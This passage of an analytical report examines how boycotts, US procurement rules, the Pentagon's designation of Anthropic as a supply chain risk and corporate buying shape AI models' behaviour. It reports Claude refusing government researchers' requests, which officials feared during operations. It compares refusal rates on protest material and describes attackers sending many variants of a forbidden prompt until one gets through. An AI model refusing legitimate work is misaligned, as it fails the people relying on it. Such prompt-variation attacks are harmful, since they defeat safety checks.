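| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

ChatGPT's downloads fell 13% on Saturday after rising 14% on Friday. If Thursday's downloads were 100, Friday's were 114, Saturday's 99 and Sunday's 94, so most of the fall reversed Friday's increase. Together, Claude's two rises increased its downloads by 107% in two days. On 2 March, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time.

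A 295% rise in the number of people deleting the app in one day may barely change market share, which depends on how many people use it in total. Lee reports percentages without the number of uninstalls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 million people have the app and 50,000 delete it on a normal day. A 295% rise means 197,500 deletions, and the extra 147,500 are 0.3% of users. Lee also found that uninstalls averaged three times their usual level from 28 February to 3 March. Four days at that rate would mean 400,000 more deletions than usual, or 0.8% of users. If the normal rate of deletion were four times higher, the loss would be about 3%. Deleting the app also doesn't close an account, and people who delete it can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

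The number of daily users is a better measure of switching. It fell by about 17% over the weekend, but people who use ChatGPT for work or study tend to use it less on Saturdays and Sundays. Lee put the fall at only 2% compared with the previous week. Visits to the ChatGPT website were 17% below the previous week, but Lee dates the earlier figure to 23 February, a Monday, while the later figure is for a Sunday.

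Claude grew quickly partly because it started small. Its daily users in the US rose by 27% over the three days, but Lee notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger. If that ratio held in the US, Claude's gain was equal to less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's users.

### How many people quit?

In early March QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million supporters, counting people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). By June the campaign's website said that four million people had taken action, a figure it based on signatures, social media shares and app data, as Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reports. One person can sign, share and cancel, and someone who has never used ChatGPT can share a post, so these totals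 are best read as pledges and expressions of support, not as a count of people who left.

*How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) points out that even the full 2.5 million supporters claimed would be a small share of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, about 0.3%. The effect on revenue could be larger, because the campaign asked people to cancel paid plans. Alberto puts the number of paying subscribers at roughly 50 million. If all 2.5 million supporters had cancelled a $20 monthly plan, OpenAI would have lost 5% of its subscribers and $600 million a year, about 2% of its $30 billion revenue target for 2026. The true loss was almost certainly much lower.

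### Did the change last?

The research group Epoch AI (2026) worked with the polling company Ipsos to ask three separate samples of American adults which AI services they had used in the past week.

| Dates | Respondents | Used Claude | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 March | 2,021 | 3.0% | 2.4% to 3.6% |
| 13–15 March | 2,028 | 4.4% | 3.7% to 5.2% |
| 3–5 April | 1,020 | 4.3% | 3.4% to 5.4% |

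Claude use rose between the first two surveys and stayed higher for at least three more weeks. If the samples are accurate, about 1.3% of adults, or 3.5 million people, had started using Claude since the first survey. In that first survey, 31% of adults had used ChatGPT and 21% had used Gemini (Ipsos, 2026).

The statistical evidence for a trend is weak. Only 50 to 90 people in each survey used Claude. Epoch AI fitted a line through the three points and got a one-sided p-value of 0.0448, meaning that a rise at least this steep would appear by chance about one time in 22 if Claude's use were flat. Claude was the only service with a significant upward trend, but if an analyst tests ten services whose use is flat, the chance that at least one will show such a trend is more than a third, assuming the tests are independent. When Epoch AI corrected for ten tests, no trend remained significant.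 It doesn't think the correction is required, because it regards the Claude test as its main one, planned in advance.

This series also has no survey from before the boycott. People who answered on 3 March about the past week could already have included their use of Claude on the weekend of the deal, so the surveys measure what happened after the first rush. The test looked only for services that were growing and therefore can't show whether ChatGPT lost users.

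Three other companies tracked use over a longer period. Edison Research polled about 1,000 American adults in early February and again in mid-May (PPC Land, *65% of Americans now use AI weekly*, 2026). Comscore measured prompts from a large panel of volunteers (Digiday, *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*, 2026). Apptopia estimated daily app use for Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO*.

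| Company and measure | Period | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edison: adults who used it in the past week | February to May | 4% to 9% | 36% to 43% | 25% to 38% |
| Comscore: share of prompts | January to June | 2% to 11% | 70% to 50% | 17% to 30% |
| Apptopia: share of daily app users | January to September | 1.4% to 14.9% | 41.8% to 30.7% | – |

All three found that Claude grew. Edison also found that ChatGPT gained seven points during the months of the boycott, because many more Americans were using AI, so ChatGPT's share of the market could fall even as its audience grew. Google's Gemini gained more than Claude on both measures that cover it, though Google had no part in the dispute. This makes it harder to attribute ChatGPT's smaller share mainly to users punishing OpenAI for the Pentagon deal.

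Apptopia's download figures are consistent with this. Claude's monthly US downloads rose by 6.75 million between January and March, while downloads of all AI apps rose by 6.46 million. Downloads of the other apps fell by only about 290,000 combined, so most of Claude's new downloads added to the total. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the following month, which suggests that many of them used both.

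Some of Claude's growth later faded. Comscore counted 1.1 million desktop conversations with Claude in October 2025. TV Technology's *Comscore’s New AI Intelligence Report Shows Massive Growth for Claude* (2026) reports growth of 1,858% by March, which implies about 21.5 million conversations that month. The count reached nearly 40 million in April and fell to 22.3 million in June. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger* (2026) reports that, in a panel that tracks emailed receipts, Claude also added subscribers more slowly in July and August and lost more of its existing ones. Some of the people who started using Claude in the spring may have left, or people may have worked less over the summer.

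Estimates of ChatGPT's position in the autumn differ, though they can do so without any being wrong, because sessions, prompts and daily users are different measures. The firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had a record 61 billion sessions in September, about 81% of the total for six chatbots, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). A record number of sessions is hard to reconcile with a boycott that did lasting damage.

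None of these companies published data that tracked the people who deleted ChatGPT that weekend. Such data would show how many of them reinstalled it and distinguish them from the many other people who started using Claude in the same months.

### Other reasons for Claude's growth

Several things besides the deal could have brought people to Claude:

- Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements in February that mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before them and stayed in the top ten afterwards. If so, the dispute lifted it by nine places at most. Lee's figures imply that it was still outside the top 20 on 22 February, which would leave the dispute more of the credit.
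- Anthropic kept releasing products and models. Axios notes that several launches had already won over businesses before the dispute, and Claude Fable 5 followed in June. A new model could explain growth in the summer much better than a contract signed in February.
- Claude Code had made Anthropic popular with programmers. Alberto puts the company's share of the market for AI coding at 54%, against 21% for OpenAI. Someone who uses Claude at work may well install it at home.
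- The dispute was free publicity. Only 6% of American adults had ever used Claude in mid-February, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Edison found that the proportion who had heard of it doubled from 21% to 42% between February and May. Some of these people may have tried Claude out of curiosity, with no opinion about the Pentagon.

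The timing also weakens the case that the boycott caused people to switch. Alberto says that Claude's share of daily users in the US tripled in February because of the dispute, but OpenAI announced its deal on the last weekend of the month. ChatGPT's share of daily users had already dropped from 57% to 42% between August 2025 and February 2026.

The deal still probably caused some of the movement. Claude's downloads jumped on the two days when the news broke, while Gemini's rose by only 9%. Claude also became the top free iPhone app in six countries outside the US, including Germany and Norway, where far fewer people would have seen the Super Bowl advertisements. Press attention can explain those rankings too, so they are mainly evidence against the advertisements as the cause.

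Some people who switched to Claude because of the dispute may have done so to oppose Trump, rather than over surveillance or weapons. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and Republicans were already less likely than Democrats to choose Claude in the experiment by Törnberg and colleagues.

### Conduct and values

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that Claude's surge shows the market rewarding Anthropic's mission more than its critics had expected. That may be true of the company, but a person who moved from ChatGPT to Claude on 28 February had seen no change in either model's behaviour since the week before. The deal concerned a classified system that the public can't use. Amodei's statement also mentions custom models for national security customers, so the Claude the military used may have differed from the one in the app.

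The boycott still contributes to the selection term of the Price equation if Claude and ChatGPT differ in some disposition, but the disposition that spreads need not be the one users care about. In the Oversight Board's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests for protest material about the restrictive countries, against 24% for GPT-5.2, so people who left ChatGPT to defend civil liberties could have ended up with an assistant less willing to help dissidents. If 5% of all use moved from a model like GPT-5.2 to one like Claude Sonnet 4, the average refusal rate on such requests would rise by 1.75 percentage points.

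The boycott could select for a value such as opposition to mass surveillance only if a company's conduct is a good guide to how its model behaves. The link is plausible, since a company that turns down surveillance work might also train its model to refuse to compile a file on a private citizen. Users can't easily test an assistant's values, so they may reasonably judge it by its maker. *Pathways to AGI* counts Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, among the commitments that prepared the company for the dispute. But to show that the link holds, researchers would have to give ChatGPT and Claude the same surveillance requests and compare the answers. If the two behaved alike, the boycott would have rewarded Anthropic's conduct without changing the values of the average model.

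A boycott could also work through the revision term, if a company losing customers retrained its model. OpenAI's visible response was to rewrite the contract, but it announced no change to how ChatGPT handles surveillance requests from the public.

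## Can government purchasing rules select for a model's politics?

A government can favour models with certain politics by refusing to buy the others. The United States adopted such a rule in 2025, but vendors can comply largely by providing documents, and there is little public evidence that any developer has changed a model's politics to qualify. The Pentagon's decision to drop Claude is a clearer case of a government rejecting a model partly over its behaviour, though that dispute was about military use and refusals rather than left-right politics. Government contracts brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue.

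### From one contract to every customer

A purchasing rule attaches a condition to a contract. A developer that doesn't meet the condition loses the sale, so the direct effect on adoption can't exceed what the government would have bought. The rule has a wider effect, called spillover, if the developer meets the condition by changing the model it sells to everyone.

Suppose government contracts provide 1% of a developer's revenue, and agencies demand a change in how its model answers political questions. The developer could give up the contracts, build a separate version for the government if that costs less than the contracts earn, or change the model for everyone. Changing it for everyone makes financial sense only if it drives away less than about 1% of the developer's other business. If other customers like the change, the developer already had a reason to make it. A small contract is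 therefore decisive only when other customers hardly care, which may be true of many political answers.

Governments can put more of a developer's revenue at risk by applying the condition to their suppliers as well. If those suppliers provide another 10% of the developer's revenue and all of them have to drop the model, the developer stands to lose 11% instead of 1%.

### The order on "woke AI"

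President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. One of its examples is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, which matches the complaints about Gemini's pictures in 2024. The order allows agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles:

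- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: the model does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

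A model could comply with the neutrality principle and still have a political slant. The principle covers only intentional slant, and a developer may not know that its training data or its users' ratings have slanted a model. The order also lets vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, so a model could keep a political leaning that its developer had disclosed.

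A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it fails and the agency ends the contract, the vendor pays the cost of taking the system out of service. That cost could be large if many other systems depend on the model.

The order applies only to what the government buys, and its text advises officials to be hesitant about regulating models in the private market. At the signing, however, Trump encouraged all American companies to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). The order gives no one the power to require this outside government purchasing.

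### What vendors have to show

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in December 2025 (Vought, 2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, they must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

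If an agency thinks the intended use calls for it, it can ask for more, including system prompts, content filters and the results of tests for political bias, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. Under the guidance, agencies decide whether to ask for those results, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that the budget office had told vendors to measure and disclose political bias.

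The guidance sets no limit on how slanted a model may be, but it lets agencies use vendors' disclosures to compare bids if they include this in the criteria when they invite offers. An agency that did so could favour models with less perceived slant. This would probably have helped Google in 2025, when readers rated its models close to neutral.

Vought advises agencies to make the required documents a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to amend those contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office renews it, and it does not bind national security systems.

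The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, added its own contract clause in September 2026. The clause's title refers to the "basic safeguarding of data", and most of the duties described in Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) concern data rather than politics. Contractors must protect government data, report certain security incidents within 72 hours, and meet requirements for how their AI systems perform. They must also tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of learning that they have materially violated the clause.

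One of these duties generally bars contractors from using government data to train models for other customers without permission, so officials' conversations shouldn't shape the models the public uses. But contractors keep general improvements that contain or reveal no government data, and these could include a change in how a model handles politics.

### The "supply chain risk" label

The Pentagon dropped Claude under different rules. After Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes", Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them and gave the military six months to phase them out, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for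 firms tied to foreign adversaries.

Besides affecting Anthropic's own contracts, the label let the department tell its other suppliers to remove Claude from the work they did for it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says officials asked contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products. Contractors have to do this only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

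Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the one made under a law that covers sabotage by an "adversary". She called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), and her injunction against it still stands. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation was made under a 2018 law that covers risks from "any person". The majority held that the law applies even if the supplier has no hostile intentions, but the dissenting judge disagreed.

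The appeals court's reasons directly concerned the model's behaviour. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that the government's evidence included Claude's refusals to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations, and the court's majority found this concern reasonable.

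Anthropic had since resolved the refusals the court cited, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version of its model, after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its models, so this reasoning could apply to any vendor whose model might refuse a military request.

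The two courts disagree about why the government acted against Anthropic. Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of a company that had spoken out. The appeals court found that they acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. Lin's finding would make the case mainly about company conduct, while the appeals court's would make it about what Anthropic lets customers do with Claude, with Claude's refusals as part of the evidence.

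In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, blamed the terms of service. He complained that they rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which go beyond the two uses Amodei had named in February.

The label still applies, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026: *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

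### Who took over the work

OpenAI had its agreement within hours, but moving the work took months. In September, Michael said about 90% of classified work had moved, including all work on Maven, a military data system run by Palantir. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael led the move, so he had a reason to praise the replacements.

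정 (2026), relaying a BBC report in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, writes that by 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than planned, and had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. When CNBC asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, Michael ruled out only war and supply chain activities and the uses that Anthropic refuses.

Some officials still chose Claude for themselves. One told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the government's platform, which couldn't build agents or read his inbox, rather than the models on it.

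### What the label cost Anthropic

Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the prospectus described in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Revenue grew rapidly throughout the dispute:

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Stage of the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion | Claude in use on classified systems |
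| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | Trump's order and Hegseth's label |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Pentagon moving work to other models |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | Rulings in both courts |

The 2025 figure comes from TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*, and the April to June figure from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The January to March figure is the half-year total of $16.3 billion minus the April to June figure. The last figure is less certain. The company gave it to prospective investors, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*, which cites Business Insider, and it is not in the public filing's results.

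If government contracts had provided a full 1% of revenue in the first half of 2026, losing all of them would have cost $163 million over six months. The larger risk was that other customers would leave. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion cost it billions in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed this. A loss of $3 billion would equal about a tenth of Anthropic's revenue from April to September. Growth this fast could hide a loss of that size, so the revenue figures don't disprove the claim. They do show that other customers spent much more on Claude despite the label.

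Other American companies have watched a rival lose its military work and keep growing, which weakens the threat of losing government contracts.

### Licensing

A government that controls whether a model may be offered has much more influence than one that is only a customer. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, a larger effect than the Pentagon's label ever had.

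China uses licensing to regulate what models write. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They require content to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

China's cybersecurity standards committee published technical requirements for these assessments in February 2024. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should decline, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The questions to answer must include some about China's political system, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions. The American guidance has no equivalent pass mark.

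A Chinese developer that fails loses its whole public market at home, so it has a much stronger reason to change its model than an American company that might lose 1% of its revenue. The change would mostly happen before release, so it would count as revision rather than selection.

Licensing can also affect people abroad. If a developer trains a model to pass the assessment and then publishes its weights, everyone who downloads the model gets the habits it was trained to have. The American guidance accounts for this possibility by letting agencies ask vendors about changes they made to comply with another government's rules. But the Oversight Board's tests don't show a clear effect, since DeepSeek's two models refused requests about the restrictive countries roughly as often as the American models Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

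### Has any developer changed a model to qualify?

Anthropic comes closest, because it resolved the refusals that government users had complained about, though it still lost the contract. It is unclear whether it retrained the model or only changed its settings. The refusals also concerned government tasks, so resolving them would not necessarily have changed Claude's politics.

The Pentagon's other suppliers provide versions tuned for government use, according to Vincent. ClaudeGov was also a separate version. Separate versions limit spillover because a developer can change the government's copy without changing anyone else's. If the government accounts for 1% of a model's use, even a large change to its copy barely affects the model's average behaviour across all use.

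Grok is the best candidate for a public model that changed because of the order, given the shift Brookings found. But Musk was campaigning against "woke" AI before the order, so xAI had a reason to change Grok even without a government contract.

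## Do companies choose cautious models to avoid liability and embarrassment?

Companies have good reason to worry about what their chatbots write, but there is little evidence that this makes them pick more cautious models. Most seem to buy the model that does the work best and add caution through filters, instructions and contracts. In the best-documented case where a developer's safety measures affected a large company's choice, the measures put the company off.

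A cautious model here means one that more readily declines, hedges or admits it doesn't know. The argument that companies pay for caution has four steps:

1. A company that puts a model in front of the public, called the deployer, has to answer for what the model writes.
2. Bad answers cost the deployer enough to matter.
3. Buyers can tell in advance which models will give fewer bad answers.
4. Buyers will accept a higher price, weaker performance or more refusals to get one of those models.

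### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong?

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It linked to a page with the actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot wrote. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ruled that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, including a chatbot's answers, and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812.

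The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but later rulings support the idea that whoever relies on a model's output is responsible for it. In May 2025, for example, two law firms in California had to pay about $31,000 for a court filing with false citations that AI tools had produced.

Developers and vendors can be liable too. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let a job applicant sue the software company Workday on the theory that its screening tools acted as an agent of the employers who used them. Anthropic warns investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But a court in Georgia rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI in 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, so a company that deploys a model can't assume the developer will share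 liability.

The first step of the argument is fairly well supported, but it doesn't show that a more cautious model would have helped. Air Canada's chatbot gave an ordinary but incorrect answer to a routine question. A cautious model would have prevented the loss only if it had declined to describe the policy, and a chatbot that won't describe an airline's policies isn't much use to the airline.

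In January 2024 a customer embarrassed the delivery firm DPD by getting its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD responded by switching off the AI part of the chatbot. A more cautious model would probably have declined both of the customer's requests.

### When is caution worth paying for?

Suppose a company is choosing between two models that cost the same, and one is more cautious. The cautious model is the better buy if

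Δp · L > Δr · h

Here Δp is how much less often the cautious model gives a harmful answer, and L is the average cost of a harmful answer, including bad publicity. Δr is how much more often it refuses a harmless request, and h is the cost of each such refusal.

In an invented example, a cautious model gives one harmful answer in every 100,000 chats, its rival gives two, and each harmful answer costs the company $10,000 on average. The cautious model therefore saves 10 cents a chat. If it also refuses a harmless request in two more of every 100 chats, and staff must handle each one at a cost of $6, the refusals cost 12 cents a chat and the rival is the better choice. If a harmful answer costs $50,000, the saving rises to 50 cents a chat and the cautious model is clearly better.

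Whether to choose a cautious model depends on the cost of rare events, and buyers have little evidence for estimating it. The award in Moffatt v. Air Canada was small, while a scandal that reached the national news could cost millions.

Buyers also can't easily measure how often models give harmful answers. In a pilot of 5,000 chats, the cautious model in this example would produce about 100 extra refusals, while even the less cautious model would have a 90% chance of giving no harmful answers. The buyer would therefore see the drawback of caution but probably not its benefit. Published safety scores could help, though API rankings are only a rough guide to the chat products that companies license for their staff.

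### Insurance and indemnities

Insurance could make it easier for companies to put a price on caution. If an insurer charged less to companies that used a cautious model, they would see the benefit in their premiums and wouldn't need to estimate the risk themselves.

Insurers have mostly moved towards limiting their cover for AI. In late 2025, WR Berkley and other American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI.

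An exclusion like this makes a bad answer more expensive for the deployer, which strengthens the second step of the argument. But it applies equally to every model, so a company that loses its cover has a reason to use less AI or supervise it more closely, and only a weak reason to prefer one developer to another. Specialist policies are more promising for cautious models. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling cover for AI errors through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025, and it assesses a customer's system before insuring it. If it charged more for riskier models, developers could compete on caution.

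The main developers offer similar indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's legal costs, so these give companies little reason to choose one developer over another. Microsoft promised in September 2023 to defend business customers against copyright claims over its AI assistants' output, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises within four months. These promises cover intellectual property, so they wouldn't have helped Air Canada. Microsoft's also requires customers to have used the content filters built into its products, so the protection depends more on those filters than on how the model itself tends to behave.

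### What buyers say they want

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, asked 600 people who make technology decisions at American companies about their use of AI in 2024. Among companies that had switched models, 46% gave security and safety as a reason, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% wider capabilities. This is weak evidence that companies prefer cautious models, because the four reasons are within five points of each other and "security and safety" combines different concerns. A company that worries a supplier will leak its files wants data protection, which it could get with a very incautious model.

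Banks' demands suggest that data protection is a large part of companies' concern about liability and embarrassment. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include several of the largest American banks, worked with Anthropic on the conditions for using its strongest models. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), they wanted to settle who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated review can see, and when a human may look. None of these conditions covers what the model refuses or how much it hedges, but the banks were negotiating over data storage and may have dealt with the model's behaviour elsewhere.

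A company's official buyers may also have less say over which model it uses than its procurement process suggests. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a statement in Anthropic's prospectus that individual users "seed adoption" that later spreads to whole organisations. If so, employees choose first, and the legal department then decides whether to allow what they are already using. Employees don't bear the company's liability, so they have less reason to value caution.

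A poll of American voters reported in Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) gives this some support. Of the people who had used AI in the past week, 36% had used it for work, but only about 18% said their job provided a chatbot. Epoch AI concludes that many workers bring in their own tools. But another 18% weren't sure whether their employer provided one, so the gap could be much smaller.

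### Caution or coding?

Anthropic is the obvious test of whether companies pay for caution, because it presents itself as safety-focused and sells mostly to businesses. They provided 80% of its revenue, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile, claims that Anthropic's governance and safety research have made it the "default choice" in finance, law, defence and healthcare. The profile also cites Claude's large lead over OpenAI in AI coding.

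Inter Capital calls the coding figures independent, but they match two surveys that Menlo published in July and December 2025. The December survey estimated that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on language models, against 27% for OpenAI. Anthropic's lead was therefore larger in coding (54% to 21%) than overall. If coding made up half of the spending (an invented figure), Anthropic would have had 26% of the rest and OpenAI 33%. If it made up a third, the two would have been roughly level, at 33% and 30%. So coding could account for most or all of Anthropic's lead, although the numbers come from Menlo, which profits when Anthropic does well.

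Fear of liability doesn't easily explain Claude's lead in coding. A company's programmers normally check code before it affects customers, whereas a customer-service chatbot writes directly to the public. If companies chose Claude to avoid embarrassment, we would expect its lead to be largest in customer service. Caution is still useful in a coding assistant, for instance if it asks before deleting files, but a survey of spending can't show whether companies chose Claude for this caution or for the quality of its code.

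Anthropic's growth also came largely from companies that had already chosen it. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900% in September 2026, meaning that existing customers, as a group, spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. The number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900. Concern about liability might help explain why a company signs a contract, but it doesn't explain why the company then spends nine times as much on the model. We would expect that increase if the model had become able to do much more of the work.

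The New Republic also reports that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Microsoft also resells Claude through its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, so part of that money probably reflects the choices of programmers at many other companies.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 147% to 45% when Claude seemed to fall behind on quality. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames several disappointing Claude models, a strong rival from OpenAI, and the rule on storing customers' data that came with Fable 5. He adds that demand may also dip in the summer. This is one commentator's reading, but none of his explanations is that Claude wasn't cautious enough.

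A procurement experiment would give better evidence. Researchers could show corporate buyers pairs of offers that varied at random in price, coding score, refusal rate and past incidents. They could then fit a discrete choice model to the decisions to estimate how much performance buyers would give up for fewer incidents, though the buyers would not face the pressure of a real budget.

### Microsoft and Fable 5

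When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and replies for 30 days. Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their data. The rule affected organisations with a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic discards prompts and replies once it has processed them. Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works, and a system that discards each request can't detect the pattern.

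The next day, Warren (2026) reported in The Verge (*Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns*) that Microsoft employees could not choose the model in internal versions of GitHub Copilot. Microsoft's lawyers were still studying the new rule, and the main worries were customers' data and confidential information. Employees could still use all the other Claude models, which kept zero data retention. Microsoft had meanwhile started selling Fable 5 to its own customers.

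The data rule is a convincing cause because Microsoft left the other Claude models in place, which it would have had little reason to do if it had simply wanted to push its staff towards its own products. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that Microsoft was already cancelling employees' licences for Claude Code, but describes this as probably unrelated. The account rests on unnamed sources, and neither company had commented when Babu covered the story for Reuters. It also describes a review in progress, so it doesn't show what the lawyers decided.

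Help Net Security reports the same problem at regulated firms, which understood the reason for the rule but couldn't use the models because Anthropic would have become another company holding their sensitive data. They would have had to notify customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy their own storage rules. Anthropic's caution about misuse had created a different legal risk for its buyers. Inter Capital says that Anthropic's caution wins customers in these same industries.

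Anthropic had predicted in a company report that its data retention policy would be "unpopular with customers" and could harm the business if competitors did not follow (quoted in Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). OpenAI announced its own zero-retention offer in August (Engadget, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement for the policy and promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor until the new system was ready (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). It began releasing an early version of the new system on 23 November.

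Under the new system, companies still have to keep the data for 30 days, but they keep it in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of attack and alerts the customer, whose security staff now have to deal with the alerts. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't read the conversations.

OpenAI's offer probably added pressure but is unlikely to have prompted the change, since the banks had already spent months on the design. It is unclear how much business Anthropic lost in the meantime. Microsoft programmers who couldn't use Fable 5 could use Claude Opus instead and remain Anthropic users.

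### Buying caution separately

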